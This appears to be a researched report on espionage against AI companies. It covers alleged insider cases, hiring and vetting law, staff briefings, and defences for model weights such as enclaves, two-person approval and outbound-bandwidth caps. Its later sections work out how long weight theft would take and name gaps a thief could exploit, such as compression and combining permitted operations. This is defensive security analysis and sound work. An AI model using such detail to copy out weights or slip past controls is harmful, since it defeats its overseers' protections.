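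The FBI also cites questions Alfozan allegedly asked an office software tool about OpenAI's meeting rooms and calendars, and his wife's AI chatbot about the recorder. Gioino (2026) reports in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* that he, his wife and a third family member had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for October 12. The FBI arrested him on October 9, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day.

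The FBI's director, Kash Patel, and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, announced the arrest together, and Clayton spoke of protecting American intellectual property "from foreign threats". Prosecutors have charged Alfozan only with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken communications, which carries up to five years in prison. They have not charged Alfozan with acting for a foreign state or stealing trade secrets. They can win a conviction without showing who wanted the recordings, or even that the device captured anything useful.

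Prosecutors argued that Alfozan might flee because of his Saudi ties. In a court filing, they alleged that he had exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages throughout 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family, who was trying to recruit him for a new AI project in Saudi Arabia. In May this person wrote that Saudi Arabia needed Alfozan more than the United States did, and he allegedly replied "100" in agreement. The Saudi consulate had also offered to help with his bail. On October 19, Judge Alex Tse ordered him held until trial, citing concern about his ties to Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026).

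The two sides also disagree about the departure of Alfozan's wife and baby son soon after the arrest. Prosecutors say the Saudi government paid for their original tickets and that, after the airline cancelled the flight, a member of the Saudi military booked them business-class seats to Qatar. The defence says the member of the military was her brother-in-law, and that she left because of her visa and planned to return to support her husband. Alfozan pleaded not guilty on November 6, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

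In another filing in November, prosecutors said that Alfozan had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential documents, and alleged that he was affiliated with the Saudi government (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). His lawyer, David Rizk, said that by the government's own admission investigators had "found no new evidence to support the theory" that he was stealing trade secrets, or to support "speculation" that he was a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that nobody should presume the investigation was complete. On November 24, Tse agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*). The trial is due to start on January 20, 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January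 trial*).

The bond decision concerned whether he would return to court, so it is little evidence of whether he is guilty. The messages and the consulate's help could also have an innocent explanation. Saudi Arabia is spending heavily on AI and has good reason to recruit a Saudi engineer from OpenAI, and consulates routinely help citizens who have been arrested. To convict him as an unregistered foreign agent, prosecutors would have to show that he had agreed to act in the United States under Saudi direction or control, which a job offer alone would not prove.

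American prosecutors have proved this sort of charge before. In 2022 a San Francisco jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia, in a case about information on the kingdom's critics. The evidence included an expensive watch and at least $300,000 in payments. In Alfozan's case, the physical evidence about the recorders looks strong, but a jury has not yet tested it. It is unknown who the recordings were for, and a government, a competitor or an investor could have used them.

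### Jensen Huang and Alice Huang

In the Nvidia case, chief executive Jensen Huang may have been a target, but nobody has put the evidence before a court. Alice Huang, who is not related to him, is a Chinese businesswoman and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia's AI chips. US authorities have looked into whether Megaspeed helped China obtain chips that US rules bar it from buying.

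The New York Times reported in October that the two had had a relationship, and that US authorities had investigated her and concluded she was a Chinese intelligence asset, according to *Nvidia probes whether CEO Huang was target of foreign spying* (2026). On November 8, Jensen Huang told employees that he had been unfaithful to his wife and took "full responsibility". Neither he nor Nvidia named the woman. Nvidia said independent directors, with outside lawyers, would investigate whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted him, and that the board had no reason to believe national security or Nvidia's secrets had been compromised. Huang promised to cooperate and at first stayed in charge, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Board Opens Independent Probe Into Jensen Huang After Affair Admission* (2026).

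Anonymous American officials reportedly assess that the MSS recruited Alice Huang. Prosecutors have not charged her with any crime. China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the spying allegations on November 9 as a smear campaign, according to *What we know* (2026). Jensen Huang has said he does not believe that she was a spy. His opinion is not strong evidence, because a skilled agent would have hidden her spying from him and he has an interest in the allegation being false.

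The dispute quickly spread to chip exports. *Nvidia faces deepening scrutiny over China chip ties, CEO affair* (2026) reported that by November 10 the relationship was alleged to have helped at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips reach China, and that Nvidia had lost about $430 billion in market value over two trading sessions. President Trump said the FBI was looking into the affair. Jensen Huang had resigned by November 13, according to YAC News' *Jensen Huang quits Nvidia as smuggling and espionage inquiries widen* (2026), which noted that nobody had established what he knew.

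The export allegations and the espionage allegations need different evidence. Investigators should be able to trace orders, shipments and payments if chips reached China illegally, whether or not anyone involved was a spy. Alice Huang, if she did report to the MSS, may have passed on only impressions of Nvidia's plans and of Washington's export policy, without affecting any shipments. In *How the Alice Huang case fits the US China chip cold war*, Gupta (2026) also treats the espionage claims as unproven.

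The phrase "intelligence asset" can mean either someone who takes orders and money from an intelligence officer or someone who merely answers an official's questions after each trip, as some Chinese executives have had to. The American officials may have evidence that Alice Huang did more than answer questions, but they have not published it.

The executive has confirmed only that he had an affair. He lost his position within days of admitting it, which shows how much an allegation of this kind can damage a company before anyone has tested it. There is also reason to be cautious about the reports, because rivals, political opponents and officials who favour tighter export controls all had something to gain from his fall.

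### How the cases came to light

Google's systems had been logging Ding's uploads since May 2022, but the company discovered them only 19 months later. After an alert in December, Google interviewed him and accepted his written promise. It searched the logs in full only after learning that he had pitched to investors at a conference in Beijing. Companies can look for signs like these without secret intelligence by checking whether employees run other businesses and reviewing their earlier downloads when a new one seems odd.

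Someone found an unfamiliar device behind a television at OpenAI. Investigators then used an abandoned bag to identify the person in the camera footage. Neither discovery depended on knowing that Alfozan was in touch with a Saudi royal. From that contact alone, OpenAI could have concluded only that an employee might be about to take another job.

It is not publicly known what first led US authorities to suspect Alice Huang. Megaspeed's large purchases of restricted chips had drawn official attention, and her contact with Jensen Huang was not hidden, since television cameras filmed her at a dinner he hosted in Taipei in May 2025. Nvidia's board announced its investigation only after the press reports, though a company could reasonably have asked earlier about a close relationship between its chief executive and someone who had worked for a customer.

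### Why a state's role is hard to prove

An intelligence service that recruits a source tries to leave as little evidence as possible, and often works through companies or people with no visible connection to it. The source's actions are much easier to document. Prosecutors could use Google's logs to prove that Ding took the files, but not to prove what he was thinking at the time.

The case against Xu was stronger because the FBI controlled the other side of the conversation. Investigators can seldom arrange this, because they must learn of an approach while it is happening and persuade the target to help. Nobody has reported evidence of an intelligence officer directing either Ding or Alfozan.

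Even an obvious link to a state does not guarantee a conviction. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped its case against the Pangang companies, the first Chinese state-owned enterprise it had prosecuted under the Economic Espionage Act. The department ended the case a week into the trial and gave no explanation, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. The reason may have been unrelated to the strength of the evidence.

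An intelligence agency can base an assessment on secret evidence, such as an intercepted call or a source inside the MSS, and can state it as a probability. Prosecutors need evidence they can show to a defendant and a jury, and an agency may let a case go rather than reveal how it learned something. The officials who suspect Alice Huang may therefore be right even if prosecutors never charge her. But outsiders cannot tell whether an assessment based on secret evidence is sound.

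Employers can act without knowing whether a government was involved. Google could lock Ding out, and OpenAI could dismiss Alfozan, because of what each appeared to have done at work.

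## Hiring checks, staff briefings and company security teams

By the time their employers acted, Ding had worked at Google for four years and Alfozan at OpenAI for more than one. Companies also try to prevent trouble earlier, by checking people before hiring them and warning staff about approaches. Hiring checks have limits, though. Google hired Ding years before his uploads began, and no public evidence suggests there was anything for a check to find at that point.

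### What hiring checks catch and miss

American employers must inspect documents showing a new employee's identity and permission to work in the country. Many also compare the details with government records through E-Verify, a federal system. This check catches invented names and numbers, but it can miss a stolen identity, because the name, birth date and Social Security number all belong to a real person.

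The company, or an agency it pays, then asks universities and former employers to confirm the CV. This usually exposes invented degrees, if the checker looks up the university's phone number independently. Former employers often confirm only dates and job titles because they fear lawsuits, and whoever answers the phone at a sham company will confirm a false work history.

Vetting can fail even when the record is accurate, because someone has to interpret it. British officials vetted the physicist Klaus Fuchs several times during the 1940s. They had a 1934 report from the German consul in Bristol that he was a Communist, but they discounted it because Nazi officials had a motive to smear a refugee.

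A conflict-of-interest declaration lists an employee's outside jobs, shareholdings and research grants, and sometimes relatives who work for a competitor or a government. It costs little and prompts honest people to think about, say, a paid advisory post at a foreign university. It doesn't catch people who conceal their interests, as Ding did when he told Google about neither of his Chinese start-ups. But if a declaration turns out to be false, the employer can dismiss the person for lying without having to prove theft.

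Repeated checks matter because most people who betray an employer did not join intending to do so. In 2013 a British government agency that advises on protective security published a study of about 120 insider cases, and only 6% of them involved deliberate infiltration. A company can repeat its searches of court records, company registers and sanctions lists every year or two. Such searches might have turned up Ding's Shanghai company, but they would not reveal an affair, a debt to a friend or a threat to a parent.

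The law also limits how far a company can investigate people. An American employer that buys a background report on someone needs that person's written consent, and must show them the report before rejecting them because of it. California bars employers from demanding passwords to personal social media accounts. Some security chiefs recommend wider checks that cover people's social contacts and finances, and even include polygraphs, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026).

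### Applicants with false identities

In its 2026 securities filing, Anthropic warned about applicants using false identities and said it expected such applications to continue, Constantin reported. The passage does not identify the applicants or indicate whether any were hired.

The best-documented applicants of this kind are North Korean remote workers. Court cases suggest that their main aim is usually to earn wages for the North Korean government, though ASIS International, a professional body for security managers, describes their goal as corporate espionage.

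The scheme needs an accomplice in the United States. A programmer, often based in China or Russia, applies for a remote job with a stolen American identity. The employer posts a laptop to the accomplice, who installs software that lets the programmer control it from abroad, so the connection appears to come from an American home. Christina Chapman kept dozens of these laptops at her house in Arizona. She pleaded guilty in 2025, and a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. Prosecutors said the scheme she took part in had used 68 stolen identities, affected 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million.

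In July 2024 KnowBe4, a company that trains office workers to recognise online deception, said that it had hired a North Korean programmer. He had completed four video interviews, and he passed the background check because he was using a real American's identity. The company discovered the deception only when he began loading malware onto his work laptop.

Someone who takes a job only for the salary still has an insider's access. In January 2025 the FBI warned that some North Korean workers had copied their employers' source code and demanded money to keep it private. That June, prosecutors said a North Korean worker had accessed files at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment, including export-controlled data.

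Employers can make the scheme much harder by requiring new staff to collect their laptops in person and show identity documents. An accomplice could still turn up instead, but would have to resemble the person who was interviewed. Someone who gets through is difficult to spot. Athow and Hale (2026) explain in *A candidate who was hostile from day one never produces that baseline* that monitoring for changes in a person's behaviour may miss a planted applicant, because there is no innocent period to compare with.

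The MSS has less need for false names because it can recruit real graduates, before or after a company hires them. Checks on their CVs will find nothing false.

### Discrimination law and the deemed-export rule

In the United States, a company worried about espionage cannot legally refuse to hire people because they were born in China or Russia. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers with at least 15 staff from discriminating by national origin, which includes birthplace and ancestry. The Immigration and Nationality Act also bans discrimination by citizenship status, except where a law, regulation or government contract requires it. This ban protects US citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents. Employers may reject people on temporary work visas because of their visa status, but not because of their national origin.

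Export law sometimes requires employers to ask about nationality. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that under the "deemed export" rule, a company that shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in California counts as exporting it to that person's country. The company therefore needs a licence if sending the technology there would require one. The relevant country is the person's most recent one of citizenship or permanent residence, so an engineer born in Shanghai who later became Canadian counts as Canadian. The rule does not cover published research and applies only to technology that is on the government's control lists or subject to a special order, such as know-how for making some advanced chips.

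The two sets of rules are compatible in principle, because the export rule does not apply to US citizens, permanent residents, refugees or people granted asylum, who are nearly the same groups that the immigration law protects. A company still has to find out who needs a licence without letting the answer unlawfully influence whom it hires. Getting a licence can take months, so a manager in a hurry has a reason to choose someone who doesn't need one.

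The Justice Department advises employers to keep questions about export controls separate from the check on a person's right to work. General Motors had combined them, and agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000. The same year, the department sued SpaceX, alleging that it had refused to consider refugees and people granted asylum because it wrongly believed that export law forbade hiring them. SpaceX fought the case, and the department dropped it in February 2025.

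Neither set of rules closely follows the risk of espionage. Suppose two chip engineers were born in Shanghai and both have parents there, but one has become an American citizen and the other is on a work visa. The company may need a licence before the visa holder sees a controlled design, and must treat the citizen like any other American. Yet an MSS officer could threaten either engineer's family. Screening by birthplace instead would turn away many loyal people and would not stop someone like David Slater, the US Air Force employee who sent defence information to a supposed girlfriend online.

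### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

Export rules can suddenly affect an AI company's own staff. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then its newest models. Kahn (2026) reported that the order applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and that it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

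The order reportedly followed a warning that users could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models to find and exploit software flaws, rather than a case of spying by staff. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a second letter on June 26 exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and those of certain trusted partners, but only for Mythos 5. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the original order.

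The order's legal basis is doubtful. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and, as Harvard Law Review points out, someone who types a question and reads the answer never sees the model's code or weights. The department's published opinions had also treated remote use of cloud software as falling outside export controls. The government could answer that a foreign rival can use access for distillation, but the rules don't treat handing over a finished program as a deemed export, even though the recipient can, with difficulty, work out its source code.

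For an employee who works with the weights directly, access probably does count as a release. Harvard Law Review notes that a January 2025 rule would have put model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it that May.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A company that builds such controls will hold a record of its employees' nationalities, and would be wise to keep it away from managers who decide on hiring and promotion.

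### How a security clearance differs

A government security clearance involves a much deeper check. Applicants for top-secret clearance fill in a long form about their homes, jobs, debts, relatives and foreign contacts, and some questions cover the past ten years. Investigators interview them and people who know them. Lying on the form is a federal crime, whereas someone who lies to a private employer usually risks only dismissal. After approving someone, the government uses automated checks to look for new arrests, debts and other warning signs.

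AI companies cannot simply pay the US government to give their staff security clearances. The government clears people to work on its own secrets, not to protect a private company's model weights, and it rarely clears foreign nationals, who make up many of the field's researchers. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, told agencies to help willing AI companies with vetting, but this vetting is not equivalent to a clearance.

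A clearance does not guarantee loyalty. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, held one the whole time he spied for Moscow, from 1985 until his arrest in 1994. A clearance can even make its holder a target for spies. Dickson Yeo's fake consultancy collected hundreds of CVs from people with clearances. Heavy vetting also discourages applicants. Kyzer (2026) argues in *The next counterintelligence threat may be hiding in federal hiring* that federal agencies need to recognise how foreign intelligence services exploit recruiting, without making it harder to hire the people the agencies need. Delays are a bigger problem for AI companies, because a candidate who waits months for an answer may already have joined a competitor.

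### What companies tell their staff

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all gave staff advice about spies in 2026. It ranged from avoiding strangers at industry events to not drinking alone in hotel bars, according to IANS. It is unclear which company gave which advice.

According to the Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), OpenAI's briefings include old cases in which Russian intelligence sent women with champagne to American diplomats' hotel rooms, and later tried other women and men. The article summarises a Wall Street Journal report but gets Alfozan's name wrong. Leading AI companies also require staff to use privacy screens on public transport and to wipe whiteboards so that nobody can get information through the cleaners. Clothing with the company's name on it can also be a problem, because a stranger on a train can use it to pick out an employee to talk to.

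Staff lose nothing by using a privacy screen, but avoiding strangers at a conference is harder because researchers go there largely to meet people they don't know. Advice about what to discuss would be easier to follow than advice about whom to meet. A researcher can talk freely about published work with someone new, and check who employs that person before a second meeting.

Briefings that focus on seduction may also prepare people for the wrong approach. The Ukrainian technology site InternetUA (2026), summarising a TechCrunch article, reports that feigned friendship from someone posing as an investor or customer can work better than romance, because fewer people are suspicious of it. Personal assistants and ordinary engineers are targets as well as executives. One warning sign is a new acquaintance who keeps turning up "by chance" at events.

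There is little public evidence on how well such briefings work. The Google engineer who reported a woman from his gym did what he would have been taught in a briefing, but it is not known whether any training prompted him.

### The proposal not to send single men abroad

The New York Times reported in December 2026 that some companies had discussed not sending single male employees to conferences abroad. It is not publicly known which companies these were or whether any adopted the idea.

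Such a rule would probably be illegal. Title VII bars employers from allocating work opportunities based on sex, and California law also forbids discrimination based on marital status. Conferences lead to collaborations and job offers, so a man who had to stay at home could argue that the rule had harmed his career.

The rule would also miss many likely targets. Married people can be easier to blackmail, because they have more to lose if someone tells their family. Women are also targets: during the Cold War, East German intelligence sent men to seduce secretaries in West German ministries. An approach doesn't require foreign travel either. The Google engineer met the woman in New York, and Slater's correspondent reached him through a dating site.

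The worry behind the proposal is reasonable, because someone alone in an unfamiliar city has nobody nearby to notice a new friend. A company can deal with that by sending employees in pairs, whatever their sex or marital status, and giving them a number to call at any hour.

### Reporting an approach without blame

People who report an approach may have to admit something embarrassing, such as an affair, undisclosed paid consulting or a document they should not have shared. If David Zheng, the GE Aviation engineer, had gone to the company's security staff after his trip to China, he would have had to admit that he had given a lecture without disclosing it and had copied documents. Intelligence officers benefit from small secrets like these because each one makes it harder for the target to ask for help.

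An AI company could promise that nobody will lose their job for being approached by a spy or for promptly admitting a minor breach. American pilots have a similar protection. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which they report their own mistakes, and the aviation regulator generally does not punish an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and a company could not sensibly extend its promise to someone who had deliberately sold secrets. China also offers leniency to encourage people to come forward, as in the case of the researcher Zhang.

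Employees also need to trust whoever takes the report. OpenAI has dismissed three researchers after a leak investigation, according to Huxiu. Whether or not those dismissals were justified, a colleague with something awkward to report might not want to tell the same investigators. Companies could help by providing a separate contact who can explain the consequences before taking names.

Companies also have to act on what staff report. Some OpenAI employees raised security concerns with its leaders and board even before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, according to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters story based on five people familiar with the matter. Some thought management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".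 OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme was working. According to one of Reuters' sources, a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August.

Concerns about senior people are the hardest to report. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI operative, told Fortune that companies should give others a way to step in when the boss won't listen. Huxiu notes that security teams have no veto over executives. A company could let its head of security take concerns about executives directly to an independent director.

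### How many people the companies have hired

Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November. OpenAI hired nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026, and Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. Ma reports that Reuters compiled these figures using data from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company. Most of the jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year.

Revelio infers such figures from job profiles rather than company payrolls. People with an intelligence background may leave a sensitive job off their profiles, while a cybersecurity analyst who mentions counterintelligence might be counted as a counterintelligence specialist. The numbers are so small that a few errors would change them substantially. The figures also count new hires rather than team size, and AI companies have been hiring quickly in most departments. The increase at Anthropic is large enough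 that it is probably real, but it is not good evidence that the company takes espionage more seriously than OpenAI does.

Job adverts show what company security teams do. Huxiu reports that OpenAI has been looking for a senior global security investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance, on a base salary of $230,400 to $500,000. The investigator would run inquiries lasting months, using computer logs, access records and interviews, and would also examine suppliers. In early 2024, OpenAI advertised for an insider-risk investigator with three years' experience, on a salary of up to $275,000. Anthropic is looking for a threat-intelligence engineer to track outside groups that target AI companies, and has a separate internal-risk job that includes sensitive interviews with staff. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, is looking for an intelligence officer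 based in Taiwan.

Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a risk-management firm, told Reuters that demand for experienced people exceeds supply. He has an interest in saying so, but the salaries support his claim. The clearance requirement worsens the shortage because it rules out almost everyone who is not an American citizen.

### Former intelligence officials at AI companies

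AI companies have brought in former senior government officials. Former NSA director Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, became the company's head of corporate security in August 2025. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes former CIA deputy director David Cohen, former NSA cybersecurity director Dave Luber and former senator Roy Blunt.

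Unlike most software executives, former officials know how foreign intelligence services work and whom to call at the FBI. But those who become advisers or directors do not investigate staff themselves, and companies may want them for other reasons. Intelligence Online's *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026) links the rush for former intelligence staff to government business, and describes contracts with the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon as lifelines for AI companies whose valuations might fall. The same person could therefore be helping a company to guard against espionage and to sell its models to US intelligence agencies.

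Privacy campaigners worry instead about government access to users' data. When Nakasone joined OpenAI, Edward Snowden, who had leaked the NSA's secrets, told people never to trust the company, which holds the private conversations of a vast number of users. There is no public evidence that Nakasone or the others have given American agencies improper access to data. The appointments could still discourage some employees from reporting foreign pressure. A Chinese engineer whose parents the MSS has visited, for example, may be reluctant to tell a security department run by a former FBI official, even though that official may be well placed to help.

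## Limiting what one person can see or take

Hiring checks and briefings sometimes fail, so companies also need controls that work even when a trusted employee is spying undetected for an intelligence service. These controls limit what any one person can open, copy or carry out of the building, which also limits what a hacker can do with an employee's stolen password.

### Least-privilege access

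Under least-privilege access, employees can open only the files and systems that their current work requires. Linwei Ding's lawyers argued that Google had allowed far wider access than that to the documents he copied.

A stricter version makes access temporary. An engineer who has to repair a server gives a reason, confirms the request with a physical security key and receives permission that soon expires. Anthropic (2026) lists a system like this for model weights among the security plans it first published in October 2024. The company called the plans non-binding but said many of the measures were already in place.

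People lose time waiting for permission, and a manager who is tired of approving requests may grant more access than necessary. Old permissions pile up as employees change teams, unless someone regularly removes them. Some people, especially the administrators who run the permission system, need wide access under any policy, and that access makes them attractive to an intelligence service.

### Compartmentation

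Compartmentation means dividing secrets so that each person sees only what their work requires. It covers meetings and conversations as well as files. In an AI company, one team might know how training data is filtered and another might know the order of the training stages, with only a few people knowing both.

Two spies at Los Alamos could reveal very different amounts. David Greenglass, an Army machinist, made parts for implosion experiments but knew little of the theory, so he could pass on only rough sketches and descriptions. Klaus Fuchs needed to know how implosion worked to do his job, so compartmentalization could not have kept that knowledge from him.

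*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the American research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), treats compartmentation as the main defence for training methods and similar knowledge. In the mildest form it describes, teams stop sharing sensitive research with people who don't need it. A stricter company sets up formal compartments, each with a list of members and its own confidentiality agreement. It can then encrypt each compartment separately, so that even an administrator in one cannot read the files of another. In the strictest form, nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. This restriction would be particularly hard to apply in AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas.

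AI tools can also undo the separation. An internal coding assistant that can read all of a company's code may show engineers material from compartments they do not belong to.

### Approval by two people

Some actions, such as copying a model's weights or changing who can open them, are too dangerous to leave to one person. A company can set its systems to refuse these until a second authorised employee agrees. One way is to split a decryption key between two people so that neither can unlock the file alone. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI companies against the most capable states, recommends such methods for the most sensitive models, with a specially vetted custodian as at least one of the two people.

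A recruited employee then has to recruit or deceive a colleague, who may report the attempt. But deceiving a colleague may not be difficult. The one who scanned Ding's badge at Google apparently did so just because Ding asked. Someone who approves dozens of routine requests a day may also stop reading them. Changing the pairs regularly makes collusion harder but does little to prevent inattention.

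The company also needs a second person available at night in case a server fails when only one engineer is awake. If it allows one person to act alone in an emergency, a thief can try to create one.

### Keeping weights behind a narrow interface

Most employees who work with a model need only its answers, its test results or a retrained version, not a copy of its weights. A company can therefore keep the weights on a few isolated servers and have staff send requests through a program that returns only the results. Anthropic planned research tools that give no direct access to the weights.

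In the draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues call these isolated servers "weight enclaves". The servers run only software that the company has tested and signed, and nobody may write and run code on them interactively. This would slow researchers who study a model's internal workings, because they need direct access to the weights and often try many small changes in a day.

An attacker might still combine several permitted operations to extract something that no single one would reveal. According to Thiergart and colleagues, current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this. An interface also protects only the copies of the weights behind it. The speaker in *Security*, a May 2025 talk, said that researchers at AI companies sometimes still had weights on their laptops, but expected companies to move them into data centres.

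### How long it would take to copy a model

Model weights are large, so a company can make them harder to steal by limiting how much data leaves the data centre. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if the limit is 10 gigabytes, a thief can't take more than that over the network, whatever method they use.

Suppose a model has one trillion weights and each takes up two bytes. Together they come to 2 trillion bytes, or 2 terabytes. A link that carries 10 gigabits a second moves 1.25 billion bytes a second, so a thief could copy the weights in 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. Now suppose the company caps all outbound traffic at 100,000 bytes a second:

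2,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 20,000,000 seconds, or about 231 days.

The thief would have to use the entire allowance to finish even that quickly, and everyone else's work would stop. A thief who used only a tenth of it to avoid notice would need more than six years.

| What the thief wants | Size | Time at 10 gigabits a second | Time at 100,000 bytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full model weights | 2 terabytes | 27 minutes | 231 days |
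| 14,000 pages of plain text | 42 megabytes | Less than a second | 7 minutes |
| A 20-page description of a training method | 60 kilobytes | Less than a second | Less than a second |
| An idea that an employee remembers | None | No connection needed | No connection needed |

The second row uses roughly the number of pages that prosecutors said Ding took, at 3,000 bytes a page. Diagrams would make the files larger, but Ding had almost a year to take them, so the cap that protects the weights for months would hardly have slowed him.

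Ideas are even harder to contain, because an employee can memorise a simple one at work and explain it to someone elsewhere. Experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that some of the most important insights in AI are simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Their report's examples include the transformer's attention mechanism, on which modern language models depend.

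Even for weights, the protection depends on how low the company can set the cap. If each answer arrives at 500 bytes a second, a cap of 100,000 bytes a second lets only 200 people use the model at once. That may be enough for a research group. A public chatbot with a million simultaneous users would need a cap 5,000 times as high, and at that rate a thief could take the weights in 67 minutes. In practice, a company would divide such traffic among many sites and give each its own cap, but the protection is still weaker for a popular product than for an unreleased model.

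*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests compressing the model's answers and then lowering the cap, because text usually compresses much better than weights do. It also suggests letting the most capable model send only very short answers to a weaker one, which would write the full text for the user. A thief can also compress the weights to copy them out faster, so companies need to leave a wide margin. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines this problem.

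Anthropic already limits outbound data, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). The paper recommends that servers send messages out only in reply to outside requests, so that someone inside cannot start a transfer alone.

Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit on the connection, which would hold even if other defences failed. Larger transfers would have to be made on encrypted drives. But a 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, so the company would also need to control who handles the drives and who has the keys. The limit may also make it impossible to train one model across several data centres, because the centres have to exchange large amounts of data during training.

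### Managed devices

A managed device is a laptop or phone that the company configures and controls. The company can block uploads to personal cloud accounts, disable USB storage and allow only approved software to run. Anthropic planned to allow only approved software on staff computers and to restrict access for any computer without the latest security updates. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' list of measures against insiders also includes controls on screenshots and on copying and pasting, and a ban on using personal devices for AI research.

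Researchers dislike waiting for approval to try a new program, and some will look for ways around the rules. Managed devices also can't stop an employee from photographing confidential documents, as prosecutors allege Abdulrahman Alfozan did at OpenAI.

### Restricted rooms and sweeps for recorders

OpenAI has closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and what the Financial Times called "tented spaces". Constantin reported that its public and private meeting rooms are in separate areas with different access rules. Meta closes the Superintelligence Lab's whole building to other staff. The Financial Times relied on one person familiar with each company's plans, so the details are less certain than if the companies had published them.

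Separate areas reduce the number of people who can overhear a conversation or read a whiteboard. Door records also shorten the list of suspects when something leaks. But colleagues outside miss unplanned conversations that often help research, and separate areas don't prevent leaks by people who are allowed inside.

The draft standard from Thiergart and colleagues goes much further. It requires the most sensitive rooms to have soundproofing and shielding against radio signals, and it bans wireless devices inside them. It also bans windows unless safety rules require them. People enter through a small space between two locked doors, so that nobody can slip in behind them. At least two authorised people must be present at all times, and anyone without the highest internal clearance needs a constant escort.

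Anthropic planned regular sweeps of its premises for hidden surveillance devices. A radio detector can find a transmitting microphone, but a recorder that only stores sound may send no signal, so searchers also have to check furniture and sockets by hand or use equipment that detects electronics. A monthly sweep would probably have missed the recorder at OpenAI, which had been in place for only about two days when staff found it.

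### RAND's five security levels

AI companies often describe their defences using a scale that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues introduced in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each security level (SL) describes a system meant to stop a particular class of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
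| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or an insider with fewer resources but much better access |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking and intelligence organisations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
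| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The promised protection is less certain at higher security levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the operations in its class.

SL3 covers insiders, but mainly those without a state's resources, such as a disgruntled employee. An engineer recruited by the MSS may be getting instructions from technical experts, so stopping them probably requires SL4 or SL5.

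### Reaching the highest levels

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that began in March 2025. Its goal is that by 2028 or 2029, AI companies could reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. The preparation is long because suitable buildings and chips take years to develop. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, rely partly on a separate processor to protect their memory, and that protection was not designed to withstand physical attack.

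Security officials from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft but do not necessarily endorse all of it. The draft would sort staff into five levels of trust, with in-depth interviews of employees and their references at the top two. It leaves open whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help. In a 2025 piece for IFP, an American think tank, Nevo called for the White House to coordinate two to three years of work on SL5 across several agencies.

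Protecting ideas at these levels would change employees' lives more than protecting weights would. At the fourth level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include strict rules on foreign travel, reviews of social media use and a duty to report relationships. At the fifth, employees also could not work remotely and might be housed on site. Some of these measures resemble the Chinese travel controls that American commentators criticise, although an American employee could resign and leave the country.

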